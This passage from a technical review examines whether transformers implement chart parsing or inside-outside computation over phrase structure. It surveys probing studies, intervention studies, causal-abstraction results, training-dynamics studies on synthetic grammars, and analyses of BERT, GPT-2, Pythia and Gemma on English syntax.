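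They first trained probes to predict the steps of a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees or moves on to the next word. They then changed GPT-2's hidden states in many small steps, each in the direction that made the probe more confident of the chosen parse:

$$h'=h+\varepsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(\text{parse}\mid h).$$

If the model uses what the probe reads, continuations that fit the chosen parse should become more likely. With one of the three probes, they did, both in the small GPT-2 and in the much larger GPT-2 XL. This probe passes the hidden states for the top two trees through a small neural network. The effect was largest at layer 2 of the small model, where continuations in which the party "went on" became about eight times as likely. (Eisape and colleagues equate this with 3 nats, but 3 nats would be a factor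 of 20. A factor of eight is 3 bits.)

The other two probes, one based on linear distances and one without a stack, did not change the predictions in the expected way. The successful probe also gave less interpretable results on the control continuations, which fit both readings or neither. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

The positive result is more convincing because the probe learned only from parse trees, not from GPT-2's predictions, so nobody had tuned the edits to produce the desired output. Something that varies with the parse therefore seems to influence the next word. But the result doesn't show whether GPT-2 keeps one analysis, a few, or a full chart. A chart would contain both readings, and shifting weight from one to the other would have the same effect as editing a parser's single stack.

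### No known test of a chart entry

No known published experiment removes or swaps a chart entry in a transformer trained on an ambiguous grammar and compares the result with the algorithm's. Even the two 2026 studies closest to the question, *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* and Parley, rely on probes for their evidence about hidden states.

Parley comes closest to an intervention with "depth pruning". Training a last-word probe on an earlier layer amounts to cutting off the later layers and fitting a new output layer. However, this removes whole layers rather than a particular chart entry.

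### The test on "abc"

The running grammar shows what a decisive test would look like. Hide the first word, leaving "_ b c", and let *y* stand for the inside probability of Y over "bc", which is normally 1. The total probability has one term for each tree:

$$I(S,0,3)=\underbrace{0.5\cdot I(X,0,2)\cdot I(C,2,3)}_{\text{first word is a}}+\underbrace{0.5\cdot I(D,0,1)\cdot y}_{\text{first word is d}}=0.5+0.5\,y.$$

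The probability of "d" is therefore

$$P(d\mid \_\,b\,c)=\frac{y}{1+y}.$$

When *y* = 1, "a" and "d" each have a probability of 0.5. Removing Y sets *y* to 0, so the model should predict "a" with certainty. If Y is only partly removed, the formula predicts that the probability of "d" should fall to one third when *y* is halved and to one fifth when *y* is reduced to a quarter. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce these probabilities. Removing the X over the first two positions should have the opposite effect and leave only "d".

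The control keeps "a" visible and hides the last word, leaving "a b _". A Y can still cover the last two positions, but the algorithm now multiplies *y* by the inside probability of D over "a", which is 0. Removing Y therefore leaves the prediction "c" unchanged.

The rival explanations from earlier lead to different results:

| What the model computes | "_ b c" after removing Y | "a b _" after removing Y |
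|---|---|---|
| CKY-style chart | Only "a" | No change |
| Earley-style chart | Only "a" | No Y to remove |
| Local patterns or a shallow shortcut | No specific shift to "a" | No change, or similar damage |
| One analysis, or one fixed tree shape | Already wrong before the removal, with one word at certainty | Uninformative |
| Compressed summary | Only "a", if the edit removes "dbc" from the summary | No change |

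The two chart parsers give the same outputs, so telling them apart also requires a probe. In "a b _", only the CKY chart contains the Y.

The compressed summary passes the test because Y occurs in only one sentence, so deleting the phrase has the same effect as deleting the whole analysis. We could separate the two by adding a third type of sentence, with the rules S → E Y and E → e, and giving each of the three S rules a probability of one third. The hidden word in "_ b c" would then be equally likely to be "a", "d" or "e". A chart has a single entry for Y, and both "d" and "e" depend on it. The experimenter could use sentences that begin with "d" to learn where the model stores Y, then remove it from "_ b c". If the model reuses one entry, "d" and "e" should both disappear. If it keeps separate whole analyses, "e" should remain, with a probability of 0.5. A larger grammar should also put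 Y into trees of different shapes, because Nandakumar and colleagues' construction keeps a separate copy of each phrase for every shape.

This three-word grammar only illustrates the arithmetic, because a model can master it from the position of the gap and would have no reason to compute a Y. On a larger grammar, the experimenter can predict the result for every test string by setting one chart entry to zero and running the rest of the exact algorithm, then check whether the edited model's probabilities move to the predicted values. The test also works on GPT-type models if the grammar is written backwards. The sentences are then "cba" and "cbd", and the model has to choose between "a" and "d" after reading "cb". Removing the phrase over "cb" should leave only "a".

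Parley's grammars would suit the test, but only with different settings. His experiments use an ambiguity parameter of *f* = 1/4. Up to about *f* = 3/8, a string nearly always has only one possible tree shape, and his calculations suggest that this usually holds even when the last word is hidden. Removing an off-tree entry should then almost never affect the prediction, so the experimenter would get many cases like "a b _" and hardly any like "_ b c". Raising *f* or hiding more words would provide both kinds of case.

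### When nothing changes, and when too much does

If removing an entry doesn't change the prediction, the model may have a second copy of it. Zhao and colleagues' first construction stores Y at both "b" and "c", so erasing it at one of them would leave the other copy intact. A trained model could also rebuild the entry at a later layer from the words.

Sharma and colleagues trained four models, differing only in their random starting weights, to match a verb to its subject. Blocking second-layer attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth partly used its first layer instead, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers. One of their bracket models also used the first layer. An experimenter who finds no effect should therefore remove the entry at every position and layer where it could be, then train a fresh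 probe to check that it is gone.

A large effect can also mislead, because an edit may put the network into a state it never enters in normal use. In the bracket models, erasing two random dimensions out of 64 lowered accuracy by 20 points on average, even though those directions had no particular meaning. The control string, the predicted curve for partial removal and comparisons with random directions help to rule out this explanation.

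Swapping in values from a real run also helps, but it doesn't solve the problem for chart entries. The entry Y follows directly from the words "b" and "c", so a model that runs CKY would never naturally produce a hidden state with both words and no Y. The conflict is less severe for longer spans, because a hidden state is less likely to preserve every word of a long phrase in usable form.

### Why a perfect match can be empty

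A more basic objection is to causal abstraction itself. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, that every output is reachable from some hidden state at each layer, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

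The chart test shows why. If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from that state, compute whether its chart contains a Y, and store the answer in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can select a hidden state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then does all the parsing. Restricting the experiment to values from real inputs doesn't prevent this, because the theorem covers that case too.

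In the experiments, training found such maps. On the matching task with four items, a powerful non-linear map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. The second task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained language models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that had failed to learn the task.

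When a rotation replaced the non-linear map, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A measure of what a network has learned should behave this way. But a rotation is justified only if the model stores the variable linearly, and it may not store chart entries that way. In Zhao and colleagues' masked models, neural probes recovered the posteriors of long spans much better than linear probes did, so a linear edit could miss much of that information. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

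Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect that the model stores the information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They also suggest testing the map on new material. Their non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so it had evidently learned something about the particular names rather than about how the model represents their order.

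The new material for the chart test should be unfamiliar phrases and contexts. An experimenter could learn the location of Y from some of the word sequences that form a Y, then remove Y where other sequences form one. The same procedure should fail on an untrained network. It would also help to find Y with a probe trained only on chart entries, much as Eisape and colleagues trained theirs only on parse trees. The experimenter would then choose the edit without using the word predictions, so a shift from "a" and "d" to "a" alone would be hard to attribute to the map.

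## Evidence from training: known trees, varying trees and the order of learning

Researchers can also follow a model while it learns, and compare its predictions at each stage with those of an algorithm that knows only part of the grammar. If all the strings have the same tree shape, inside-outside reduces to belief propagation on that tree, and the model doesn't have to search for phrases. Such an experiment can therefore provide evidence of a search only if the shapes vary. For a string of 16 words, belief propagation on a binary tree covers 31 spans, including single words, while a full chart has 136.

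### Why short phrases come first

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses the random hierarchy model, a family of layered grammars whose trees all have the same shape. Every symbol rewrites as *s* symbols, so *L* rounds produce strings of *s^L* words. Each level has *v* symbols, and each symbol has *m* equally likely rules. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same sequence, so a complete string determines every label in its tree.

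Two words in such a string correlate because they have an ancestor in common. Let *C* be the probability that two given symbols occur at two given positions, minus what it would be if the positions were independent. Averaged over random grammars, its square is approximately

$$\langle C^2\rangle\approx\frac{1-f}{v^3\,m^{d}},$$

where *d* is the number of links between the two words in the tree and *f* is the fraction of possible right-hand sides that the grammar uses. Words with the same parent are two links apart, and words that share only a grandparent are four apart, so each extra level divides *C*² by *m*². A weak correlation looks like chance until the training set is large enough. A learner can therefore detect the relations within short phrases long before those between long ones.

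Correlations also reveal the hidden symbols. A pair of sibling words correlates with the rest of the string in a way that depends only on their parent, so pairs with the same parent have the same correlations. A learner that groups such pairs has in effect found the parent, and it can repeat the step one level up. It needs much less data than a learner that tabulates word sequences. In a 27-word string where every rule produces three children, the last word depends on only six symbols: its two siblings, its parent's two siblings and its grandparent's two siblings. A table would need an entry for every combination of the 26 preceding words.

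Cagnetta and colleagues apply this account to both transformers and convolutional networks, which have no attention. If a transformer learns short phrases before long ones, that order may come from the data rather than from the algorithm in its weights.

### Filtering out the upper levels

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove the upper levels of the tree from the data while leaving the lower ones intact. The full grammar produces binary trees through four rounds of rewriting, so every string has 16 symbols. The same four symbols are used at every level, and each rule has its own randomly drawn probability. Since every pair of symbols has exactly one possible parent, all 4.3 billion strings of 16 symbols are grammatical. They differ only in how probable they are, so knowing which strings are permitted would not help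 a model.

A filter parameter *k* sets how much of the tree to remove. At *k* = 0 the grammar is complete. At *k* = 2, the program draws the four symbols two levels below the root independently of one another, each with the right probability given the root, and applies the ordinary rules below that level. Words within a block of four then correlate as before, but words in different blocks are correlated only through the root. At *k* = 4 all 16 words are independent once the root is known. Belief propagation gives exact answers for each kind of data, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues had five reference algorithms, each using a different amount of the tree.

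BERT-type models with four layers and one head per layer were trained either to name the root symbol or to fill in one masked word. The models came close to the exact probabilities on both tasks. For masked words, they did so after training on at most 262,144 different strings, about one in 16,000 of the possible strings. Their probabilities also correlated highly with the exact ones on strings drawn uniformly at random, which are very unlike the training data, although the scatter was larger.

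A mismatch test is more informative. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained models on filtered data to name the root, then tested them on strings from the complete grammar. The models scored the same as belief propagation with the same filter, although a better score was possible. So the models still used the assumptions of their training data on strings where training had never rewarded them for matching that algorithm.

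As a model trained on the complete grammar, its predictions were at first closest to those of the algorithm that relates each word only to the root. They then moved towards those of algorithms that use more and more of the tree, ending with the one that uses all of it. Masked-word training took about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about ten for training to name the root, where the labels give direct information about the top of the tree.

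### Belief propagation in four layers

The upward and downward passes of belief propagation would normally take eight layers for this tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that four layers can be enough, with 28 numbers per hidden state, compared with 128 in their trained models.

In their construction, each word's state first holds the word's own message, then that of each ancestor in turn. At each step, attention collects the message of the current ancestor's sibling by averaging over the words below the sibling. The feed-forward network combines the two messages with the rule probabilities to compute the next ancestor's message. To avoid a downward pass, the network in effect runs the upward pass once for each way of filling the gap. Each state does this by also keeping a 4 × 4 table with the probability of the visible words under the current ancestor, for each symbol the ancestor could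 have and each word that could fill the gap. At the root, the network sums over the root symbols, leaving one number per candidate word.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues offer this construction as a proof that an implementation is possible, and say it is not an exact explanation of the trained models. The models' attention maps do resemble it. Attention is nearly uniform on data with no structure below the root, and on the complete grammar the layers form a hierarchy of blocks that mirrors the tree. But when the tree never changes, a head can find the sibling block from position alone, as the heads in the construction do. The maps therefore provide no evidence of how a model would find a phrase whose boundaries vary.

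Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict a word's ancestors from the hidden state at that word. After layer n, the probe could recover ancestors up to about n levels above the words, and it did worse on higher ones. Models trained on filtered data provide a good control, because the probe could recover ancestors only up to the level where filtering began. The probe also sees only one position, so it can't work out the shared ancestor of eight words unless attention has already combined their information there. This rules out the objection that the probe itself does the parsing, and does so better than a comparison with an untrained network would.

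A model doesn't need one layer per level, though. In the root task, the three-layer model needed only slightly more data than the four-layer model, and only the one-layer model was clearly inefficient. Training may tend to produce a match between layers and levels when the network has enough layers.

These results are strong evidence that transformers can learn something very close to belief propagation on a known tree. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) adds a mathematical guarantee about training for this case, proving that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn random hierarchy models. Parley notes that nobody has yet extended the result to varying trees.

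### Inferring rules without knowing the phrases

Parley and colleagues extended the random hierarchy model to varying trees. Each symbol has *m*₂ = *fv* two-symbol rules and *m*₃ = *fv*² three-symbol rules. The learner receives strings labelled with their root symbols and must predict the root symbols of new strings.

Grouping pairs by their correlations is harder here, because two adjacent words may be the two children of one symbol, two of its three children, or the end of one phrase and the start of the next. Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that deals with this in four steps:

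1. Measure how each adjacent pair and triple correlates with the root, averaged over all positions.
2. Keep the pairs with strong correlations and group those with similar profiles. Each group gets a parent symbol. This works when *v* is large, because true siblings then dominate the pair correlations.
3. Subtract from each triple the correlation due to the pairs inside it, and assign the triples that still stand out to the existing groups.
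4. Apply the inferred rules to every stretch of every string, and repeat the procedure with the resulting symbols in place of words.

The fourth step produces off-tree entries as well as correct ones, because about a fraction *f* of accidental sequences match some rule. Parley and colleagues prove that the effect of these entries on the correlations becomes negligible as *v* grows. Their algorithm can therefore learn the rules while filling a bottom-up chart, without first having to remove the wrong entries.

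It needs enough strings to tell the weakest relevant correlation from noise. If *p*₂ is the probability that a symbol uses a two-symbol rule, that number is roughly

$$P^*\simeq\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1}v\,m_3\,m_2^{\,L-1}.$$

The factor *m*₂ appears for the upper levels because trees that use two-symbol rules there have the strongest correlations, since there are fewer such rules to choose from. For eight symbols, three levels, *f* = 1/4 and *p*₂ = 1/2, the formula gives about 33,000 strings, up to an unknown constant. The same grammar has more than 10¹⁶ sentences that use only three-symbol rules.

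Parley and colleagues conjecture that trained networks need data in the same proportion. Convolutional networks needed data in this proportion at low, medium and high ambiguity. Transformers also followed the formula in a comparison that set *f* = 1/*v*. With so few rules, accidental matches become rare as *v* grows, so this comparison provides little evidence about how transformers handle heavy ambiguity.

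The comparison also included a network built to fill a parsing chart. It needed far less data than the transformer on three-level grammars, but the amount it needed grew with *v* in the same way. Since networks with such different designs follow the same law, we can't use it to determine which of them contains a chart. The law mainly reflects how much data a learner needs before it can detect the correlations. Parley and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory describes the proposed algorithm, not gradient descent.

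### Four plateaus in the loss

Parley then followed transformers as they learned to predict the last word of a string. The experiments use one random grammar with three levels, eight symbols per level and *f* = 1/4, which gives each symbol 2 two-symbol rules and 16 three-symbol rules. In the training strings, both rule lengths are equally likely at every node. The test strings use only three-symbol rules, so they all have 27 words and the same tree shape.

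Parley chose this shape because it is the hardest to learn, and calls it practically unseen in training. But the shape has a probability of about 1 in 8,000, so about 33,000 of the 268 million strings the model had trained on by the last checkpoint would have had it. The test is therefore a demanding test of generalization to new strings, but less so of generalization to a new shape.

The loss falls in steps, with a plateau at each stage. At first the model uses only the two words before the gap. Suppose these are *a* and *b*. On average, *vf* = 2 of the eight words complete a three-symbol rule that starts with *a b*, and two complete a two-symbol rule that starts with *b*. A model that can't tell which kind of rule applies has about four candidates. A model that knows the tree has two. Allowing for words that fit both rules, Parley derives

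$$\mathcal L_{\text{known}}\approx\ln(vf)=0.69,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{varying}}\approx\ln(vf)+(1-f)\ln 2=1.21.$$

Both values are in nats. A model trained on varying trees first plateaus at a loss close to 1.21. The loss later falls to the known-tree value, which suggests that the model has learned to recognise when the last phrase has three words.

The formulas assume that the number of candidates stays close to its average, which is a rough approximation when that average is two. Parley's appendix has a version without this assumption, which gives about 0.91 for known trees and 1.31 for varying ones if the counts follow a binomial distribution. Parley finds that the varying-tree formula agrees well with sampled grammars, but the value for known trees may be off by a fifth of a nat. The order of the plateaus supports the explanation more strongly than their exact values do.

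To predict the later plateaus, Parley counts how many words remain possible when the model knows the rules of the bottom *r* levels:

$$N_r=1+(v-1)\,\frac{m_3N_{r-1}-1}{v^3-1},\qquad \mathcal L_r\approx\ln N_r.$$

The 1 in the recurrence counts the correct word. Each of the other seven words remains a candidate only if it would complete a triple that is a rule of a parent that is still possible, and knowing another level of rules leaves fewer such parents. Starting from *N*₁ = 2, the recurrence gives 1.42 and then 1.30 candidates.

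Parley also computes these losses for varying trees by running inside-outside with the real rules at the lower levels and uniform averages in place of the rules above them. The results are practically the same as on a known tree. The table combines the predicted losses with the phrase label that becomes readable at each stage:

| Stage | Predicted loss (nats) | What the model can use | Newly readable label | Training steps at checkpoint |
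|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.21 | Two preceding words, last phrase of unknown length | None | 1,024 |
| 1b | 0.69 | Two preceding words, last phrase known to have three | Words 22–24 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Rules of the bottom two levels | Words 19–21 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 0.26 | All rules | Words 1–9 | 2,097,152 |

Stage 1b is the best evidence that the model looks for phrase boundaries. On a known tree, the label of words 22–24 would not improve the prediction without the label of words 19–21. On varying trees it helps on its own, because if words 22–24 form a phrase of their own, the last phrase almost certainly starts at word 25. This label is the first one learned, and the model's loss falls to the known-tree value at the same stage.

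### More layers for varying trees

The two kinds of training differ most clearly in how the prediction develops from layer to layer, as Parley's last-word probes show. In a three-layer model trained on a known tree, the probe's loss reaches the first plateau after layer 1, the second after layer 2 and the optimum after layer 3. The prediction improves as the model moves up the tree, with no sign of a separate downward pass. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' four-layer construction shows how this can work without one.

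In models trained on varying trees, by contrast, the last-word prediction keeps improving after the middle layer, where the label of words 1–9 has become readable. It takes more layers to settle at Stage 3 than at Stage 2. Early in training, when the model uses only nearby words, the prediction settles after the first few layers. Parley found roughly the same pattern on strings of other shapes and lengths.

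Parley's interpretation of the second half as an outside pass needs a control. The known-tree profile comes from a three-layer model and the varying-tree profiles come from models with six and 12 layers, so depth varies along with the trees. A six-layer model trained on a known tree might also spread its computation over all its layers. If it instead reached the optimum by layer 3, the long second half would be due to the varying trees.

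Three-layer models reach the optimal loss when trained on a known tree. They don't reach it on varying trees, even though Parley widened the hidden states to match the six-layer model's parameter count, trained for about ten million steps and tried several optimiser settings. Parley conjectures that this grammar needs at least four layers. Six layers made training better and more stable, and 12 brought no further gain.

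Varying trees are evidently harder for the network. But a failure to train doesn't prove that a three-layer solution is impossible, and any procedure that first has to find the phrases could use the extra layers. The inside-outside algorithm also needs fewer than six steps for this task, even though three levels of inside and three of outside would add up to six. Parley's own version skips the inside step for the root.

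### Other ways to learn in the same stages

The plateaus indicate which rules a model uses, but they are weak evidence of how it combines them. Parley can calculate the later plateaus by counting candidates on a known tree, without searching for phrases. Any method that applied the same rules correctly would have the same loss.

Simple tables of word sequences could account for part of the curve. Stage 1b depends on only the five preceding words. There are 32,768 such sequences, and the model had seen two million strings by that checkpoint. Stage 2 depends on the last nine words. If three-symbol rules produce all nine, there are 524,288 possible sequences, and the model had seen each about four times on average, which is too few for good estimates but enough to make partial memorisation conceivable. Only Stage 3 is far beyond what a table could do, so there the model must be using phrase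 labels or something equivalent.

Even at Stage 3, this task doesn't require the model to weigh trees against each other. At *f* = 1/4, a string nearly always has only one possible tree shape, and all three-symbol rules for a given symbol are equally likely. The words that can complete a test string are therefore almost equally likely. The model has to identify which words fit, and a parser without probabilities could do that.

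A parser that never fills a chart could come close to all four plateaus. It would read from left to right, leave a phrase open for a few words until its boundaries were clear, and then store a single label for it. At the end of the string, it would gather the six symbols that bear on the last word and narrow down the candidates level by level. Its labels would become readable in the same order, and its prediction would improve in the later layers, after the labels were in place. Parley's probes can't rule out such a parser because they test only for the correct labels, and the experiments include no interventions.

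The evidence therefore supports staged learning of phrase structure much better than it supports the inside-outside algorithm. It also comes from a single-author preprint that used one grammar and one prediction per string. Training on next-word prediction at every position might organise the layers differently. On a known tree, belief propagation also gives the exact benchmark for next-word prediction, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses it at every position of 32-word strings. For varying trees, the benchmark would be a prefix-probability algorithm.

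Two changes to Parley's grammar would make the last-word task more decisive. Raising *f* well above 3/8 would give many strings several possible trees, and unequal rule probabilities would make some of those trees much more likely than others. The best prediction would then be a weighted sum over trees, and a parser that kept only one tree would have a measurably higher loss. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested graded probabilities on a known tree, and Parley tested varying trees with equally likely rules. If a model matched the exact probabilities when the trees varied and the probabilities were graded, its success would be much harder to explain without some form of dynamic programming.

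## Evidence from models trained on natural language

Researchers can compute the exact chart for a string from an artificial grammar and compare it with a model's hidden states, but they cannot do this for English because no known grammar generates it. They have therefore asked looser questions about models trained on real text, such as whether the hidden states contain a parse tree and whether a model tracks more than one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

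### Trees in BERT and RoBERTa

The best-known method is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It looks for dependency trees, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away despite standing right next to it. The probe learns a matrix *B* that makes distances between hidden states match distances in the tree:

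$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\approx d(i,j),$$

where *d* is the number of links between words *i* and *j*. Joining the words by the shortest possible set of links then gives the predicted tree. Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, an older recurrent model, but not for their baselines.

Dependency trees preserve only 54% of the phrases in the Penn Treebank, according to *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022), which therefore probes for phrases directly. Two linear classifiers take the hidden states of two neighbouring words and predict the label and relative depth of the smallest phrase that contains both. With a third classifier for one-word phrases, these predictions are enough to rebuild the labelled tree. The trees rebuilt from RoBERTa had an F1 of 82.6, compared with 51.4 for a network with BERT's design and random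 weights.

To test whether the probe relied on meaning, Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words with others from similar grammatical contexts. One altered sentence was "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". Accuracy in labelling the smallest phrase containing a given pair of words fell from 84.4% to 73.7%, but the lead over the random network fell only from 26.5 points to 25.2. Most of the gain from pretraining therefore probably doesn't depend on what the words mean.

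Both probes are designed to find a single tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes the structural probe's output as the one best undirected dependency tree. The probe's predictions form a table with a number for every pair of words, but all its targets come from the same tree. A CKY chart for the sentence about the chef would also contain a clause over "the store was out of food", because those words form a grammatical sentence by themselves. The structural probe is trained to place "store" and "was" far apart, so it can't show whether the model ever built that clause. BERT and RoBERTa also read the whole sentence at once, so they may already have used later words to resolve an ambiguity that a left-to-right model would have to leave unresolved.

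Even the trees are harder to find without training a probe on human parses. *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a method that measures how much masking one word changes BERT's representation of another, then splits the sentence where this influence is weakest. On the standard test section of the treebank, the resulting trees scored an F1 of 42.1, barely above the 39.8 for trees that always branch to the right. They also resembled those right-branching trees more than the treebank's. Niu and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that BERT contains important syntactic information but not enough to fully reproduce phrase structure. Arps and colleagues' classifiers scored much higher, which must be partly because they were trained on 38,000 parsed sentences.

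Researchers still use the structural probe on newer models, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether the probe finds abstract syntax or relies on heuristic and statistical cues, a question that remains open.

### Two readings of a garden-path sentence

A garden-path sentence first suggests one structure but turns out to have another. Most readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the object of "signed". If the next word is "was", "the bill" must instead be the subject of a new clause. A left-to-right model has to predict that next word while both structures are still possible.

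Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how two models process such sentences: Pythia-70m, which has six layers, and Gemma-2-2b, with about two billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given word. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Hanna and Mueller estimated how much switching off each feature would change the model's preference for "was", which fits the second reading, over a comma or full stop, which fits the first. They then linked the influential features into a circuit.

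In Pythia-70m, most of these features detect single words and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. Features in the later layers respond to subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. As expected, the model's preference flipped towards "was" when Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on at "bill", switched the object features off, and moved the end-of-clause activation from "bill" back to "signed". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Unlike Eisape and colleagues, who had shifted GPT-2's reading with a probe for a particular kind of parser, Hanna and Mueller did not assume a parser in advance.

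Averaged over many sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous openings. At least some sentences must therefore have activated features for both readings, because if each sentence activated features for only one, the two averages could not add up to more than 100%. A separate probe also gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last.

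This is good evidence against a parser that commits to one analysis immediately. It is much weaker evidence for a chart, because a parser limited to two or three analyses would also keep both readings that the words so far allow. An active object feature also doesn't specify where the phrase begins or what larger phrase it belongs to, as a complete chart entry would.

The circuits are also incomplete. Keeping only the selected features would give a faithfulness score of 1 if they fully accounted for the model's preference, but the scores were 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other. Hanna and Mueller say that reaching a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features, and they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Some influential features also look like shallow cues. One responds to the word "the", which fits both readings equally well.

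They then tested how the models interpret a sentence once it has resolved the ambiguity, for example by asking whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Gemma-2-2b answered such questions correctly 83.3% of the time for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other, where guessing would score 50%. Pythia-70m scored 50%, usually by giving the same answer to every question. Gemma's answers hardly used the earlier syntactic features. The features that mattered for the answers overlapped with the earlier ones by at most 0.2%, and many just favoured "Yes" or "No". Hanna and Mueller found no sign that the model repaired its first reading or built a new parse, although they can't rule out a separate circuit for this.

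A parser that keeps both readings can drop the wrong one when "smiled" arrives, so it needs no repair. The lack of repair is therefore not evidence against dynamic programming. But one might expect a model with a finished parse to use it when asked who did what, and Gemma apparently relied on other cues.

### How many parses does English need?

Garden-path sentences slow readers down far more than language models predict. These predictions are usually based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that for one construction, GPT-2's surprisal rises by about 4 bits over the words that reveal the true structure. People slow down by about 2 milliseconds per bit in ordinary sentences, so they should slow down by about 8 milliseconds here, but they slow down by more than 300.

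The small effects in GPT-2 don't show that it keeps more readings open than people do, because a model that keeps only the wrong reading can also predict too small a slowdown. Timkey and colleagues tested whether the number of readings explains the gap, using recurrent neural network grammars, which build an explicit tree as they predict words. These are not transformers, but they let the experimenter set the number of partial parses that the model keeps, here from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses generally increased the predicted slowdown (except with a single parse, where the parses were poor in all sentences). The predictions still fell far short of the human slowdown, even when the experimenters removed every parse with the correct reading.

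On ordinary sentences, surprisal matched reading times better as the number of parses considered rose, but the gains shrank quickly at around 25 parses. If prediction follows the same pattern, a parser that considers a few dozen parses might predict everyday English nearly as well as one that considers them all. It may not follow that pattern, because reading times measure human behavior, not a model's predictive accuracy.

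The experiment also shows why a chart could be useful for English. Even with 1,000 parses, the correct reading was often missing. Many of the parses agreed on the ambiguity being tested and differed only in details, such as whether a modifier would follow "the lamb". Ten independent two-way choices produce 1,024 complete parses. A chart can store the alternatives for each choice once and reuse them. If a transformer's predictions stayed accurate as such choices accumulated, that would count against the idea that it keeps a short list of complete parses. Timkey and colleagues note that researchers can't directly set the number of parses in models like GPT-2, whose parses are implicit.

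### Hierarchical rules from simple grammars

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) studied when transformers learn rules based on phrases instead of word order from English-like text. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

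Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sentences that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences that fit only the hierarchical one. They used five tasks and up to five training objectives for each. Only models trained with ordinary language modelling, which involves predicting every word in the sequence, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Their accuracy still averaged about 76% on two of the tasks, because some training runs succeeded completely and others did not.

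A model that starts to follow the hierarchical rule still contains the linear one. Partway through training, one model chose the right auxiliary in only 30% of the test questions, but it already contained a set of attention heads that chose it every time when the other heads were switched off. A different set followed the linear rule perfectly. Both sets remained for the rest of training, unless the training data included sentences that contradicted the linear rule, in which case the linear set disappeared. The same search found no such sets in untrained networks. A probe that finds hierarchical structure in a language model may therefore be reading a component that does not control most of the model's predictions.

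To explain the preference, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by their posterior probability:

$$P(G\mid D)\propto P(D\mid G)\,P(G).$$

The likelihood *P*(*D* | *G*) measures how well grammar *G* fits the data *D*. The prior *P*(*G*) is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules. They applied this to subject-verb agreement, where the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. The table gives the logarithms of the three quantities, so values closer to zero are better. A sentence type is a sequence of word classes such as determiner, singular noun, verb.

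| Training data | Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 sentence types | Context-free, hierarchical rule | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| | Regular, linear rule | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| | List of all sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| | Any word class in any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |
| 12 sentence types | Context-free, hierarchical rule | −169 | −34 | −203 |
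| | Regular, linear rule | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| | List of all sentence types | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| | Any word class in any order | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar is favored because it can reuse the same noun-phrase rules everywhere, while the regular grammar needs separate rules for each combination. Transformers trained on this data produced the verb form that the hierarchical rule requires nearly 100% of the time. With 12 types, there is too little variety for phrase rules to help, so the grammar that allows any order is favored. Transformers trained on those 12 types showed no preference for either rule.

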